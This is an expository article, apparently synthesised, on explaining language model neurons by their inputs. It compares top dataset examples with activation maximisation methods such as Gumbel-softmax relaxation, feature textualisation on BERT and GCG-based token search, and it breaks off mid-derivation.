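# Explaining language model neurons with synthesised text and n-gram graphs

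## What it means to explain a neuron by its inputs

A language model is a neural network that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Much of the computation behind that estimate runs through small numerical units called neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 of them in Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's smaller open models. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain such a model through its internal parts. One way to explain a neuron is by its inputs, which means describing which texts activate it and which do not.

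Describing the inputs a neuron responds to is only half of an explanation, because the neuron also affects later layers and the model's output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, argues that an internal unit becomes scientifically useful only once a causal test supports the meaning people assign to it. In practice, researchers start with the inputs because they need some idea of what a neuron responds to before testing what it does.

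### Tokens, neurons and activations

A language model first splits the sentence "The light turned green again" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words like these are one token each, while a misspelling such as "exmaple" may take two or three. Every token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it inside the model.

In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each token's embedding is the starting value of its residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, so the vector at "green" can include information about "light" and "turned". Feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, then process each token's vector separately.

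A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, usually the output of the wide inner step of a feed-forward layer. In the simplest design it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream vector *x* at one token, adds a constant *b*, and passes the total through a fixed function σ that flattens negative values:

$$a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The result *a* is the neuron's activation at that token. For some neuron in the middle of a model, the activations on the example sentence might run as follows (the numbers are invented):

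| Token | The | light | turned | green | again | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Most language models process text from left to right, so the activation of 6.2 at "green" depends on "The light turned green" and not on the "again" that follows. The earlier words can matter a great deal. If the same neuron reached only 0.7 on "The leaf turned green", it might be responding to traffic lights rather than to the colour, and a useful next test would be "The light turned red".

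### Reading the strongest examples

Trying out sentences by hand is slow and depends on the researcher guessing well. Researchers usually run a large corpus through the model instead, record the neuron's activation at every token, and keep the passages where it is highest, called the neuron's top dataset examples. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) drew on Neuroscope, an online catalogue of these examples. It lists the top 20 for each neuron in the model they studied, each passage 1,024 tokens long. A person then reads the passages, looks for what they share, and writes a summary such as "colours of traffic lights".

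A language model can also read the passages and summarise what activates the neuron. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for this. Their method gives the explaining model pairs of tokens and activations, with the activations rescaled to a range such as 0 to 10. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), earlier work suggests that showing more than five or ten top passages adds little.

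One weakness of the practice is that the corpus may lack the input that would reveal what the neuron responds to. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, found a neuron whose best corpus example was about horse racing, but words for motorbikes also activated it, which a reader could not have guessed from that example. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, studied a neuron that responds to "i.e." and to "for example". The odd string "i.e. for example" activated it more strongly than either phrase alone, but they did not find that string when they searched a dataset.

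A neuron may also respond separately to things that usually occur together in a corpus. If "green" nearly always follows "light" in the passages, a reader cannot tell from them whether both words affect the neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes many of the method's problems to the fact that top examples show what correlates with a high activation, which may not be what causes it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neuron's apparent meaning can even change with the corpus.

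The other weakness is that nothing in the practice measures whether the reader's summary is right. A summary such as "colours of traffic lights" gives no activation value for a new sentence, so there is no number to check against the neuron's real activation. Bills and colleagues dealt with this by having GPT-4 predict activations from the summary alone and then scoring how well the predictions matched the real ones. OpenAI, where they worked, published summaries for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and the score concerned mostly the neurons' strongest activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same summaries more strictly, treating each as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts about the concept and on no others, and found high error rates even among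 the summaries with the highest confidence.

### Activation maximisation in images

Researchers who work on image models had already met the first weakness, and they got round it by building the input instead of looking for it. Neuroscientists call the images that most excite a cell its preferred stimuli. For an artificial neuron, researchers can use calculus to construct such a stimulus from scratch. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, credits Erhan, Bengio and others with introducing the idea under the name activation maximisation. It is also called feature visualisation and, more loosely, dreaming.

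An image is a grid of numbers *x*, and the neuron's activation *a(x)* is a function of all of them. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients when a network is in training, also gives the gradient of *a* with respect to each pixel, meaning how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The method keeps the network's weights fixed and nudges the whole image in the direction of the gradient:

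$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here η is a small step size. After many repetitions the image reaches a local maximum, where no small change raises the activation further. A quite different image might still activate the neuron more strongly.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the procedure to a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They started from a blank image and maximised the score $S_c(I)$ of a class *c*, less a penalty on large pixel values:

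$$\arg\max_I \; S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

They used the raw score rather than the probability that the network derives from it, because the probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall, even if the image doesn't look much like *c*.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that optimisation without constraints produces images full of high-frequency noise, which activate the network strongly but resemble nothing in real life. The remedies all keep the image closer to natural ones. Some penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, some shift and rotate the image slightly before every step, and some use a learned model of what photographs look like. The paper places these remedies on a scale that runs from an unconstrained search, which produces the noisy images, to a search that may only pick existing photographs,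 which brings back the misleading correlations of dataset examples.

One of their cases shows how the two kinds of evidence can correct each other. A synthesised image for one neuron contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When they optimised for several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes and one curved upward, which pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples also fit this reading, and included a spoon whose colour and texture were close to dog fur. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that natural examples may serve human interpreters better than synthesised images.

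### Why text resists the same treatment

Every step of this procedure requires small changes to the input. A pixel's brightness can change from 0.50 to 0.51, and the result is still an image. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no token lies between "green" and "red".

Embeddings form a continuous space, so one can average the vectors for "green" and "red", feed the result into the model and read off an activation, even though no text produces that vector. An optimiser that moves embeddings freely can likewise reach a high activation with a list of vectors that correspond to no text. As Poerner and colleagues point out, these vectors are not guaranteed to lie close to the embeddings of real words. If they lie far away, rounding each one to the nearest real token changes the input by a large amount, and the activation may drop sharply.

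The gradient at "green" is still available, and it correctly predicts the effect of a tiny shift in the embedding. But replacing the token with "red" changes the embedding by much more, so the prediction may fail.

A computer cannot test every possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ texts of twelve tokens. Even a single step of improvement to one such text takes some 600,000 runs of the model if every possible change to a single token is tested.

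Text has the same problem with noise. Thompson and colleagues note that a small fraction of possible prompts are fluent, so a search that only maximises activation ends in gibberish. Blurring and rotating have no obvious counterpart for sentences, so the search needs some other way to favour readable text.

### Polysemantic neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which no short summary covers. Top dataset examples can hide the problem, because many such neurons seem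 to respond to one pattern at their highest activations and to the others only at lower activations.

A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The overlaps do limited harm if few concepts are present at once. Bricken and colleagues add that neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. They imagine a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token exactly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours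 the neuron that fires for both.

This is the main reason why many researchers have moved from neurons to the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector **x** as a sum of directions, with few of them active at once:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a latent, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is its activation. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total size of the activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues most closely studied an SAE with 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. One of the team scored a sample of latents and neurons for interpretability across the whole range of activations, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for the latents and 0 for the neurons, on a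 scale where scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

A latent, like a neuron, has one activation at each token, so the same methods apply to it, and they are also limited when the corpus lacks text that activates it. Some latents are "dead", meaning that nothing in the dataset activates them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports a test on 1,850 dead latents from Gemma-2 2B, with prompts built from each latent's effect on the model's output. The prompts activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in MLP layers, which shows that the dataset had lacked the right text for these latents.

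Neurons are still worth explaining now that SAEs exist. An SAE may split one concept over several latents or merge several into one, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, and they argue that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier work that identified simple neurons, which detect single tokens or n-grams (short runs of tokens). An explanation by inputs could be nearly complete for such neurons.

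### Writing new text or compiling rules

Two lines of work try to improve on reading the top examples. One applies activation maximisation to language. It generates new text by changing the tokens of a prompt until the neuron's activation stops rising, so it can find inputs that the corpus lacks. A recent form of this approach is evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), developed by Thompson and colleagues.

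The other line of work still uses examples from a corpus but replaces the reader's summary with a graph. The Neuron to Graph method (N2G) of Foote and colleagues builds the graph from short token patterns in the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. The graph predicts the neuron's activation on every token of any text, so a program can compare the predictions with the real activations and count the errors.

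Both methods can be judged on whether they find what activates the neuron and whether they describe its behaviour on ordinary text. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose that a search on the traffic-light neuron finds the string "light amber greenlight green", with an activation of 11, where the best passage in the corpus reached 6.2. The search has found a stronger trigger, but it does not show that the neuron also reaches 3 whenever a passage describes someone putting on the green of a golf course, which may be far more common. By contrast, a rule that predicts a high activation for "green" shortly after "light" could be right nine times out of ten on web pages and never lead anyone to the string that scores 11.

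## Gradient ascent on a relaxed version of the text

The first researchers who tried to write text that activates a neuron used gradient ascent, as with images, but let the input be a mixture of tokens, such as half "green" and half "red". Gradient ascent can adjust these mixtures by small amounts. When the search ends, a program replaces each mixture with a real token. This method is a relaxation, which means dropping the constraint that makes a problem hard, solving the easier problem and converting the answer back. The conversion may greatly reduce the neuron's activation.

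### Four relaxations

Poerner and colleagues compared four relaxations. In their notation, a text of *T* tokens enters the model as a list of embeddings $\mathbf{E} = [\mathbf{e}_1, \dots, \mathbf{e}_T]$, and $f(\mathbf{E})$ is the activation of the chosen neuron. The simplest relaxation lets the embeddings take any values at all, as Simonyan and colleagues had done with pixels:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{E}} f(\mathbf{E})$$

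After the search, a program replaces each vector with the nearest word. The average cosine similarity between the original vector and the word's vector was only 0.24, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

Penalties can make free embeddings easier to read. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Models for Text Analysis via Optimization and Regularization Methods*, studied small networks that sort film reviews or news stories into classes. They recorded all the activations **a** at one position of a hidden layer while the network read a real sentence. Then they searched for an input **X** that produced similar activations **a′** at the same position:

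$$\max_{\mathbf{X}} \; \mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{a}' - \lambda_1 \lVert \mathbf{X} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 \, \mathrm{Sim}(\mathbf{X})$$

The λ₁ term keeps the vectors short. The λ₂ term rewards vectors that resemble one another, so that their average may represent a single meaning. For a positive film review, the words nearest to these averages included "unflinching", "smartly" and "gritty". As a check, the network was given 15 such words in place of each original text, and it chose the same class for 93.4% of the film reviews and 84.3% of the news stories. However, this provides little evidence about what the position itself responds to, because there were only two classes of review and four of news, and any list of vaguely positive words might pass for a positive review.

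The other three relaxations that Poerner and colleagues tried put weights on words. A token can be written as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen word and 0 everywhere else. If **X** holds one such row for each token and **M** is the table of embeddings, then **E** = **XM**. Free word weights keep the table fixed and let the entries of **X** take any value:

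$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{X}} f(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{M})$$

Every input is now a combination of real word embeddings, but the combination can be unlike anything the model was trained on, such as 40 times "green" minus 25 times "red".

Softmax weights rule this out. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

$$p_{t,v} = \frac{\exp(x_{t,v})}{\sum_u \exp(x_{t,u})}$$

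Here $p_{t,v}$ is the weight of word *v* at position *t*, and the model receives **PM** instead of **XM**. The search can still end at an even blend of many words. If it does, picking the word with the largest weight discards most of the blend.

The last relaxation uses the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced for training networks that have to make discrete choices. It adds random noise *g* to the logarithm of each weight, divides by a temperature τ and applies the softmax again:

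$$\mathbf{p}_t^{\mathrm{gbl}} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left[\frac{\log \mathbf{p}_t + \mathbf{g}_t}{\tau}\right], \qquad g_{t,v} = -\log(-\log u_{t,v})$$

Each *u* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. The temperature starts high and falls slowly during the search, a process called annealing.

### How the temperature turns a blend into a token

Suppose that at one position the weights are 0.5 for "green", 0.3 for "red" and 0.2 for "amber". With the noise left out, the formula raises each weight to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.25 the power is 4, which gives 0.0625, 0.0081 and 0.0016. Dividing each by their sum, 0.0722, gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. The same calculation at other temperatures shows how the blend narrows:

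| Temperature | "green" | "red" | "amber" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Without noise, "green" would always have the largest weight. With noise, the top word can change from one step to the next. If the random draws are 0.1 for "green", 1.2 for "red" and −0.3 for "amber", the weights at a temperature of 0.25 become about 0.09, 0.91 and 0.00, so the model receives something close to the plain word "red". The formula for the noise makes each word's chance of coming out on top equal to its original weight, so "red" leads in 30% of the draws and "amber" in 20%. At low temperatures the search tries the candidates almost one at a time, in proportion to their weights, so it cannot rely on a blend that no single word can match.

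Jang and colleagues explain that low temperatures give samples close to real choices but gradients that vary a lot from draw to draw, while high temperatures give steady gradients but samples that are smooth blends. *The Concrete Distribution* (2016), which arrived at the same formula independently, says that the gradients are correct on average for the relaxed problem but biased for the original discrete one.

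Researchers disagree on how much the annealing matters. Jang and colleagues got good results with a variety of schedules, and *The Concrete Distribution* found no clear benefit from annealing in its experiments. But *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature too quickly made results much worse. All three used the formula to train networks. Someone using it to search for a text has another reason to care about the schedule, because the search has to end on real tokens.

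### Synthesised phrases for a captioning model

Poerner and colleagues tested the four relaxations on Imaginet, a network for image captions that is far smaller than today's language models. They trained their own version on 566,435 photo captions. The network has two halves that share one table of embeddings and read a caption word by word. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the photo.

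They picked 160 neurons at random from the projection layer, the last layer, and searched for the five-word phrase (5-gram) that activated each one most. In the language half, each neuron in this layer gives the score for a particular word coming next, so the "race" neuron gives the score for "race". They also tested the hidden layer, where single neurons were too easy to maximise because many inputs reach the ceiling on their activation. They therefore grouped hidden neurons with similar activation patterns and maximised each group's average activation.

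The researchers also searched the captions for the best existing phrase, as a comparison. Free embeddings, free word weights and softmax weights did worse than this corpus search once a program had converted their results to real words. The Gumbel-softmax did better than the search in both layers of both halves. Paired t-tests, which compare the two methods neuron by neuron or group by group, gave absolute *t* values between 14.1 and 33.6, with *p* below 0.001 every time. Values that large mean that the advantage was very consistent, but they don't measure its size. In the seven pairs of phrases that the paper prints, the synthesised phrase scored between 16% and 43% higher. Three of the pairs are below, with misspellings that come from Imaginet's vocabulary.

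| Neuron | Best phrase in the captions | Activation | Synthesised phrase | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "race" (language half) | finish line at a horse | 9.45 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.32 |
| "umbrella" (language half) | a woman sitting under an | 13.28 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.54 |
| No. 315 (visual half) | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.44 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.46 |

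The phrase for "race" revealed the motorbikes, but it doesn't show how much "motocycles" adds to the 13.32. Running the phrase again with that word replaced would show this.

The pairs also suggest that the two halves differ. The synthesised phrase for "umbrella" keeps "under an", which is grammatical just before "umbrella", while the phrase for the visual neuron drops "a" and "and". Poerner and colleagues saw the same tendency in other phrases and concluded that the language half had learned some syntax and that the visual half mostly ignores function words. A corpus search could hardly have shown this, because nearly every real caption contains function words.

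The Gumbel-softmax did well, but the conditions were favourable. Imaginet is small, its captions cover a narrow range of subjects, and the phrases were only five words long. Poerner and colleagues also assumed that a phrase represents a neuron better if it activates the neuron more strongly, so their comparison did not test whether the synthesised phrases helped people understand the neurons better.

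### Why the search struggled on BERT

BERT, a transformer that Google published in 2018, reads a whole sentence at once rather than from left to right. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried to repeat the success with BERT. For each neuron, they started from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated it most, kept BERT's special opening and closing tokens fixed, and optimised anything from one word to the whole sentence. (Thompson and colleagues date this work to 2018, but it appeared at a 2020 workshop on visual explanations of AI.)

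The search started from text with close to the highest activation in the corpus and could change words freely, so it should have reached a higher activation. It sometimes did, as in one run where the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, though the sentence turned to gibberish. In other runs, the search could not get back to the activation it started from. Changing a single word worked more often than changing a whole sentence, but also failed in some cases. Bäuerle and Wexler give no success rate, and they describe their results as neither fully reproducible nor predictable.

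To find out what went wrong, they looked at runs that changed only one word, where they could find the best word by trying every one in the vocabulary. For one neuron the best word was "hands". But its weight was very low early in the annealing and never recovered. By the end the search had only three word pieces left to choose from, "##pile", "##gas" and "##gles", and none of them activated the neuron much.

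The mathematics of the softmax suggests how this can happen. Let $q_v$ be the current weight of word *v* in the blend, and let $s_v$ be the rate at which the activation would rise if the blend contained more of *v*. The gradient for the underlying number $x_v$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_v} = \frac{q_v}{\tau}\left(s_v - \sum_u q_u s_u\right)$$

The rate $s_v$ is the effect of adding a little of *v* to the current blend. "Hands" could be the best word on its own and still add nothing to a blend of other words, in which case the search lowers its weight. The factor $q_v$ then makes the drop hard to reverse, because once a word's weight falls to 0.001, its gradient is multiplied by 0.001. A falling temperature usually shrinks the weight further.

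Random noise occasionally lets a low-weight word get the largest share of the blend, but a word with a weight of 0.001 would do so in only one draw in a thousand. Bäuerle and Wexler describe their method as a softmax divided by a temperature and do not mention noise. If their code also left out the noise, "hands" would not have had even this small chance.

Another difficulty was that the word "for" strongly activated one neuron, but the words closest to it in the embedding space did not. None of the neighbouring words shown was among the neuron's thirty most activating words. Gradient ascent works when the activation rises gradually towards the best input. If the activation stays low until the blend is almost exactly "for", a search that starts elsewhere has no slope to follow.

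Bäuerle and Wexler then tried an easier task with the same technique. They ran a sentence through BERT, saved the activations of an entire layer, and started from a random sentence of the same length. This time the search minimised the difference between the saved activations and those of the new input. It recovered much of the original sentence, especially from the early layers. From later layers it sometimes substituted a word with a related meaning, such as "interests" for "duties" or "venues" for "sites". Connecting words such as "for" and "and" were among the first to be lost.

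They took this as a sign that the approach had no major conceptual flaw. The result was probably better because a whole layer gives the search far more information. A BERT layer has 768 values at every token, and each limits what the input can be, whereas a single neuron has one value, which very different inputs can raise. The search also had a target that a real sentence was known to reach. Maximising one neuron offers neither advantage, so the success is weaker evidence for activation maximisation than it first seems.

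Thompson and colleagues judged that the Gumbel-softmax had failed on BERT and had worked moderately well on smaller models, and they turned to methods that swap one real token for another. Relaxation is still used for other problems. Denamganaï and Subr (2026), in *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, search for a prompt that makes a language model produce a given output. They use the Gumbel-softmax with a separate temperature for each position in the prompt, and learn these temperatures along with the word weights by gradient descent. They report reliable results with prompts of 10 and 80 tokens for outputs of 20 tokens. An earlier method that used the Gumbel-softmax without learning its temperatures was inefficient in their tests. Denamganaï and Subr have a whole sequence of output tokens to match, so their success doesn't show that learned temperatures would make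 relaxation work when the target is a single neuron's activation.

### Feature textualisation

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) asked what input would most activate a BERT neuron if it didn't have to be a real word, and whether that input would still resemble one. Their method, feature textualisation, uses free word weights, one of the relaxations that had done badly on Imaginet. The Imaginet results had to be converted into words, whereas Baeumel and colleagues studied the optimised vector itself.

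They sampled 77 of the 768 neurons in each of BERT's 12 layers, 924 in all. These neurons are coordinates of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, not of the layer's wide inner step, which most later work examines. The input was BERT's opening token, one free vector and the closing token. For each neuron, they ran 5,000 steps of gradient ascent on the free vector, with no penalty to keep it near real words. They also tried each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary to find the one that activated the neuron most.

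The optimised vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, and the best single words reached 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the word embeddings, so their extra length alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

The vectors did not resemble words either. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", and its similarity to roughly half of the vocabulary is between 0.1 and 0.2. A similarity of 0.124 is no better than chance. If word embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, a random direction in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest of 30,522 words.

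It would therefore be a mistake to explain a neuron by the words nearest to its optimised vector. For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most, even though nearby words could suggest an explanation. For one neuron in the last layer, the three nearest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting", two of which have related meanings.

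Baeumel and colleagues then asked how many neurons together it takes to encode a word. They chose 80 words at random and 20 by hand to include common ones. For each word, they found the 10, 100, 250 or 450 neurons that it activated most, ranked either by absolute activation or relative to the highest activation that any single word produced in the same neuron. They then searched for a vector that maximised the group's average activation. If the group encodes the word, this vector should lie close to the word's own vector.

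| Neurons in the group | 10 | 100 | 250 | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word is the nearest word (absolute ranking) | 1% | 22% | 36% | 53% |
| Target word is the nearest word (relative ranking) | 0% | 48% | 67% | 65% |
| Target word is among the 20 nearest (relative ranking) | 2% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| Mean cosine similarity to the target word (relative ranking) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

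The method almost never recovered the word with 10 neurons, but did so in two thirds of cases with 250. The gap between the activations produced by the optimised vector and by the word also narrowed, to a factor of 1.7 for groups of 450 neurons under the relative ranking. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode words in clusters of 250 to 450 neurons.

The figure of 250 to 450 could simply be the number of neurons needed to identify an input, rather than the number BERT uses to represent a word. The word itself determined which neurons went into its group, a circularity that Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge. An input that strongly activates 250 neurons chosen this way must therefore share a lot with the word, much as a saved layer of activations nearly determined the sentence in the reconstruction test.

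### Whether the optimised vectors discredit explanations in words

Baeumel and colleagues argue that explaining a single neuron in words misses most of what it encodes and cannot be faithful, because the best word achieves only 3% of the activation that the neuron can reach. They call the optimised vectors "maximally faithful interpretations". They also object to the Gumbel-softmax because it forces the search towards words and so excludes the inputs that activate a neuron most.

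The argument depends on which inputs an explanation has to cover. When BERT reads text, every input vector starts from the embedding of one of its 30,522 tokens, so the model never receives the vectors that produced the activation of 42.5. A hypothetical neuron could have an activation of 1.28 on "for" and 0 on every other token, whatever the context, but reach 42.5 on some vector that corresponds to no token. The explanation "activates on 'for'" would predict this neuron perfectly on every text, yet it would count as unfaithful by the 3% standard.

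Geometry alone would produce some gap between the best vector and the best word. The simplest neuron computes a weighted sum *w* · *x*, and among vectors of equal length, the one that points along *w* activates it most. If *w* pointed in a random direction, the best word would have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to it and would reach about 15% of the maximum. Baeumel and colleagues measured a lower figure, 3%, but their vectors passed through up to 12 layers of non-linear computation, which gives a search many more ways to find extreme values.

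They partly concede this point in their discussion, where they write that the optimised vectors may be adversarial inputs, strange inputs that drive a network to extreme values without showing what it normally responds to. They note that unconstrained image optimisation produces such inputs, and they report early signs that penalties bring the vectors closer to words. This concession is hard to reconcile with calling the same vectors maximally faithful.

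Their claim does hold in a narrower sense, since words are clearly not enough to describe a neuron's response to every vector that could be fed into the model. This sometimes matters in practice, because engineers can train "soft prompts", input vectors that match no token, and feed them to a model directly. But the experiment did not test whether an explanation in words can predict a neuron's activation on text, which is what someone needs in order to know how the neuron behaves when the model processes text. For each neuron, it compared the optimised vector with a single word, without the context that many neurons depend on. Baeumel and colleagues list longer inputs as future work.

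*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) comes closer to the missing test, with a different model. It splits one of a neuron's weight vectors into several parts, called channels, and describes each by its most closely related vocabulary tokens. One neuron in Gemma-2-2B has separate channels for words about time, negation and graphical interface programming. A language model wrote 40 sentences to fit each description and 40 neutral ones. In the four channels shown for this neuron, the fitting sentences produced reliably higher peak activations than the neutral ones. Those four are examples of channels that passed, and beating neutral sentences is a modest standard. Still, the word lists predicted something about the neuron's response to real sentences. Several lists of words can therefore capture part of what a neuron does, though Baeumel and colleagues may well be right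 that a single word is rarely enough to describe one.

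## Using gradients to choose which token to swap

Thompson and colleagues searched among real texts instead of mixtures. Their search replaces one token at a time and runs the model on each new text, so every activation it reports comes from real tokens. It uses the gradient only to help choose which replacements to try. The search is based on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a procedure from research on adversarial prompts, which make a model give answers it would normally refuse.

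### The gradient with respect to a token

As in the earlier relaxations, the embeddings **E** = **XM** are the product of the one-hot vectors **X** and the embedding table **M**. For a real text, this product looks up one row of **M** per token. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025), in *ADAPT*, point out that a matrix product, unlike a lookup, is differentiable, so backpropagation can continue through the embeddings to the entries of **X**.

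Let $\mathbf{g}_t$ be the gradient of the activation *f* with respect to the embedding at position *t*, and let $\mathbf{m}_v$ be the embedding of token *v*. The embedding at position *t* is the sum of all the rows $\mathbf{m}_v$, each multiplied by the entry $x_{t,v}$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,v}} = \mathbf{m}_v \cdot \mathbf{g}_t$$

The softmax search used the same rate, but GCG computes it at a real text instead of a blend of tokens.

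Swapping token *u* for token *v* lowers the entry for *u* from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for *v* from 0 to 1. If the activation kept changing at its current rate all the way, the swap would change it by

$$\hat{\Delta}_{t,\,u \to v} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,v}} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{t,u}} = (\mathbf{m}_v - \mathbf{m}_u) \cdot \mathbf{g}_t$$

In this gradient estimate, the term for *u* is the same for every candidate at a position, so the search can ignore it and rank tokens by their entries in the gradient. A single backward pass gives the entries for every token at every position. For a text of twelve tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 600,000 estimates for the compute of a few runs of the model.

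Suppose that the traffic-light neuron has an activation of 6.2 at the last token of "The light turned green", and that embeddings have only two numbers each. If the gradient at "turned" is (0.4, 1.5), the estimates for three replacements might compare with the real activations as follows (again with invented numbers):

| Token | Embedding | Entry in the gradient | Estimated activation | Real activation |
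|---|---|---|---|---|
| turned (current) | (1.0, 0.1) | 0.55 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| flashed | (0.2, 0.9) | 1.43 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| signal | (0.5, 0.7) | 1.25 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| stayed | (0.9, −0.3) | −0.09 | 5.6 | 5.9 |

The estimate identifies the two tokens that help but ranks them in the wrong order. Running the model on both gives the correct order.

Errors like these arise because the activation is not a linear function of the embeddings. The estimate uses only the first-order term of a Taylor series, and the omitted terms grow with the square of the distance between the two embeddings, or faster. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that make language models malfunction, stresses that such an approximation is most accurate near its starting point and adds that GCG compensates for the errors by testing many candidates.

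### From a shortlist to a new text

Starting from a text of fixed length, which may consist of random tokens, GCG repeats four steps:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on the current text to get the gradient estimates.
2. At each position, shortlist the *k* tokens with the highest estimates.
3. Create *r* new texts, each with one change. For each text, pick a position at random and insert a random token from the shortlist for that position.
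4. Run the model on all *r* texts and keep the one with the highest activation.

The method is "greedy" because it always continues from the best of the new texts, even if a worse one might eventually lead to a better text. The search also has to measure the activation at a fixed token, and Cardoso and colleagues use the last one.

Thompson and colleagues set *k* to 512 and *r* to 32, and ran 300 rounds on texts of twelve tokens. Each round therefore shortlists 6,144 swaps and tests 32 of them, so a complete search from one starting text takes 9,600 tests. Their method, EPO, is the same as GCG except that it works on eight texts at once and adds a reward for fluency. A run took about 200 seconds on one graphics card, mostly because the model has to process every candidate.

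In their rough experience, a smaller *k* makes the search converge faster but gives much less fluent texts. They suggest starting with a small *k* to reach a promising region quickly, then raising it to keep exploring. They did not test the settings systematically.

The shortlist can also show which tokens of a finished text matter. Thompson and colleagues used the gradient to choose 32 substitutes for each token and measured how much each one lowered the neuron's activation. If even the best substitute lowers the activation sharply, the neuron depends on that exact token. In the open language model Pythia-12B, a neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier ones.

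### When two tokens have to change together

Consider a unit that responds only to the phrase "for example" in a text of two tokens. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the first token is "for" and 0 otherwise, and let $x_2$ be 1 if the second token is "example" and 0 otherwise. The unit's activation is

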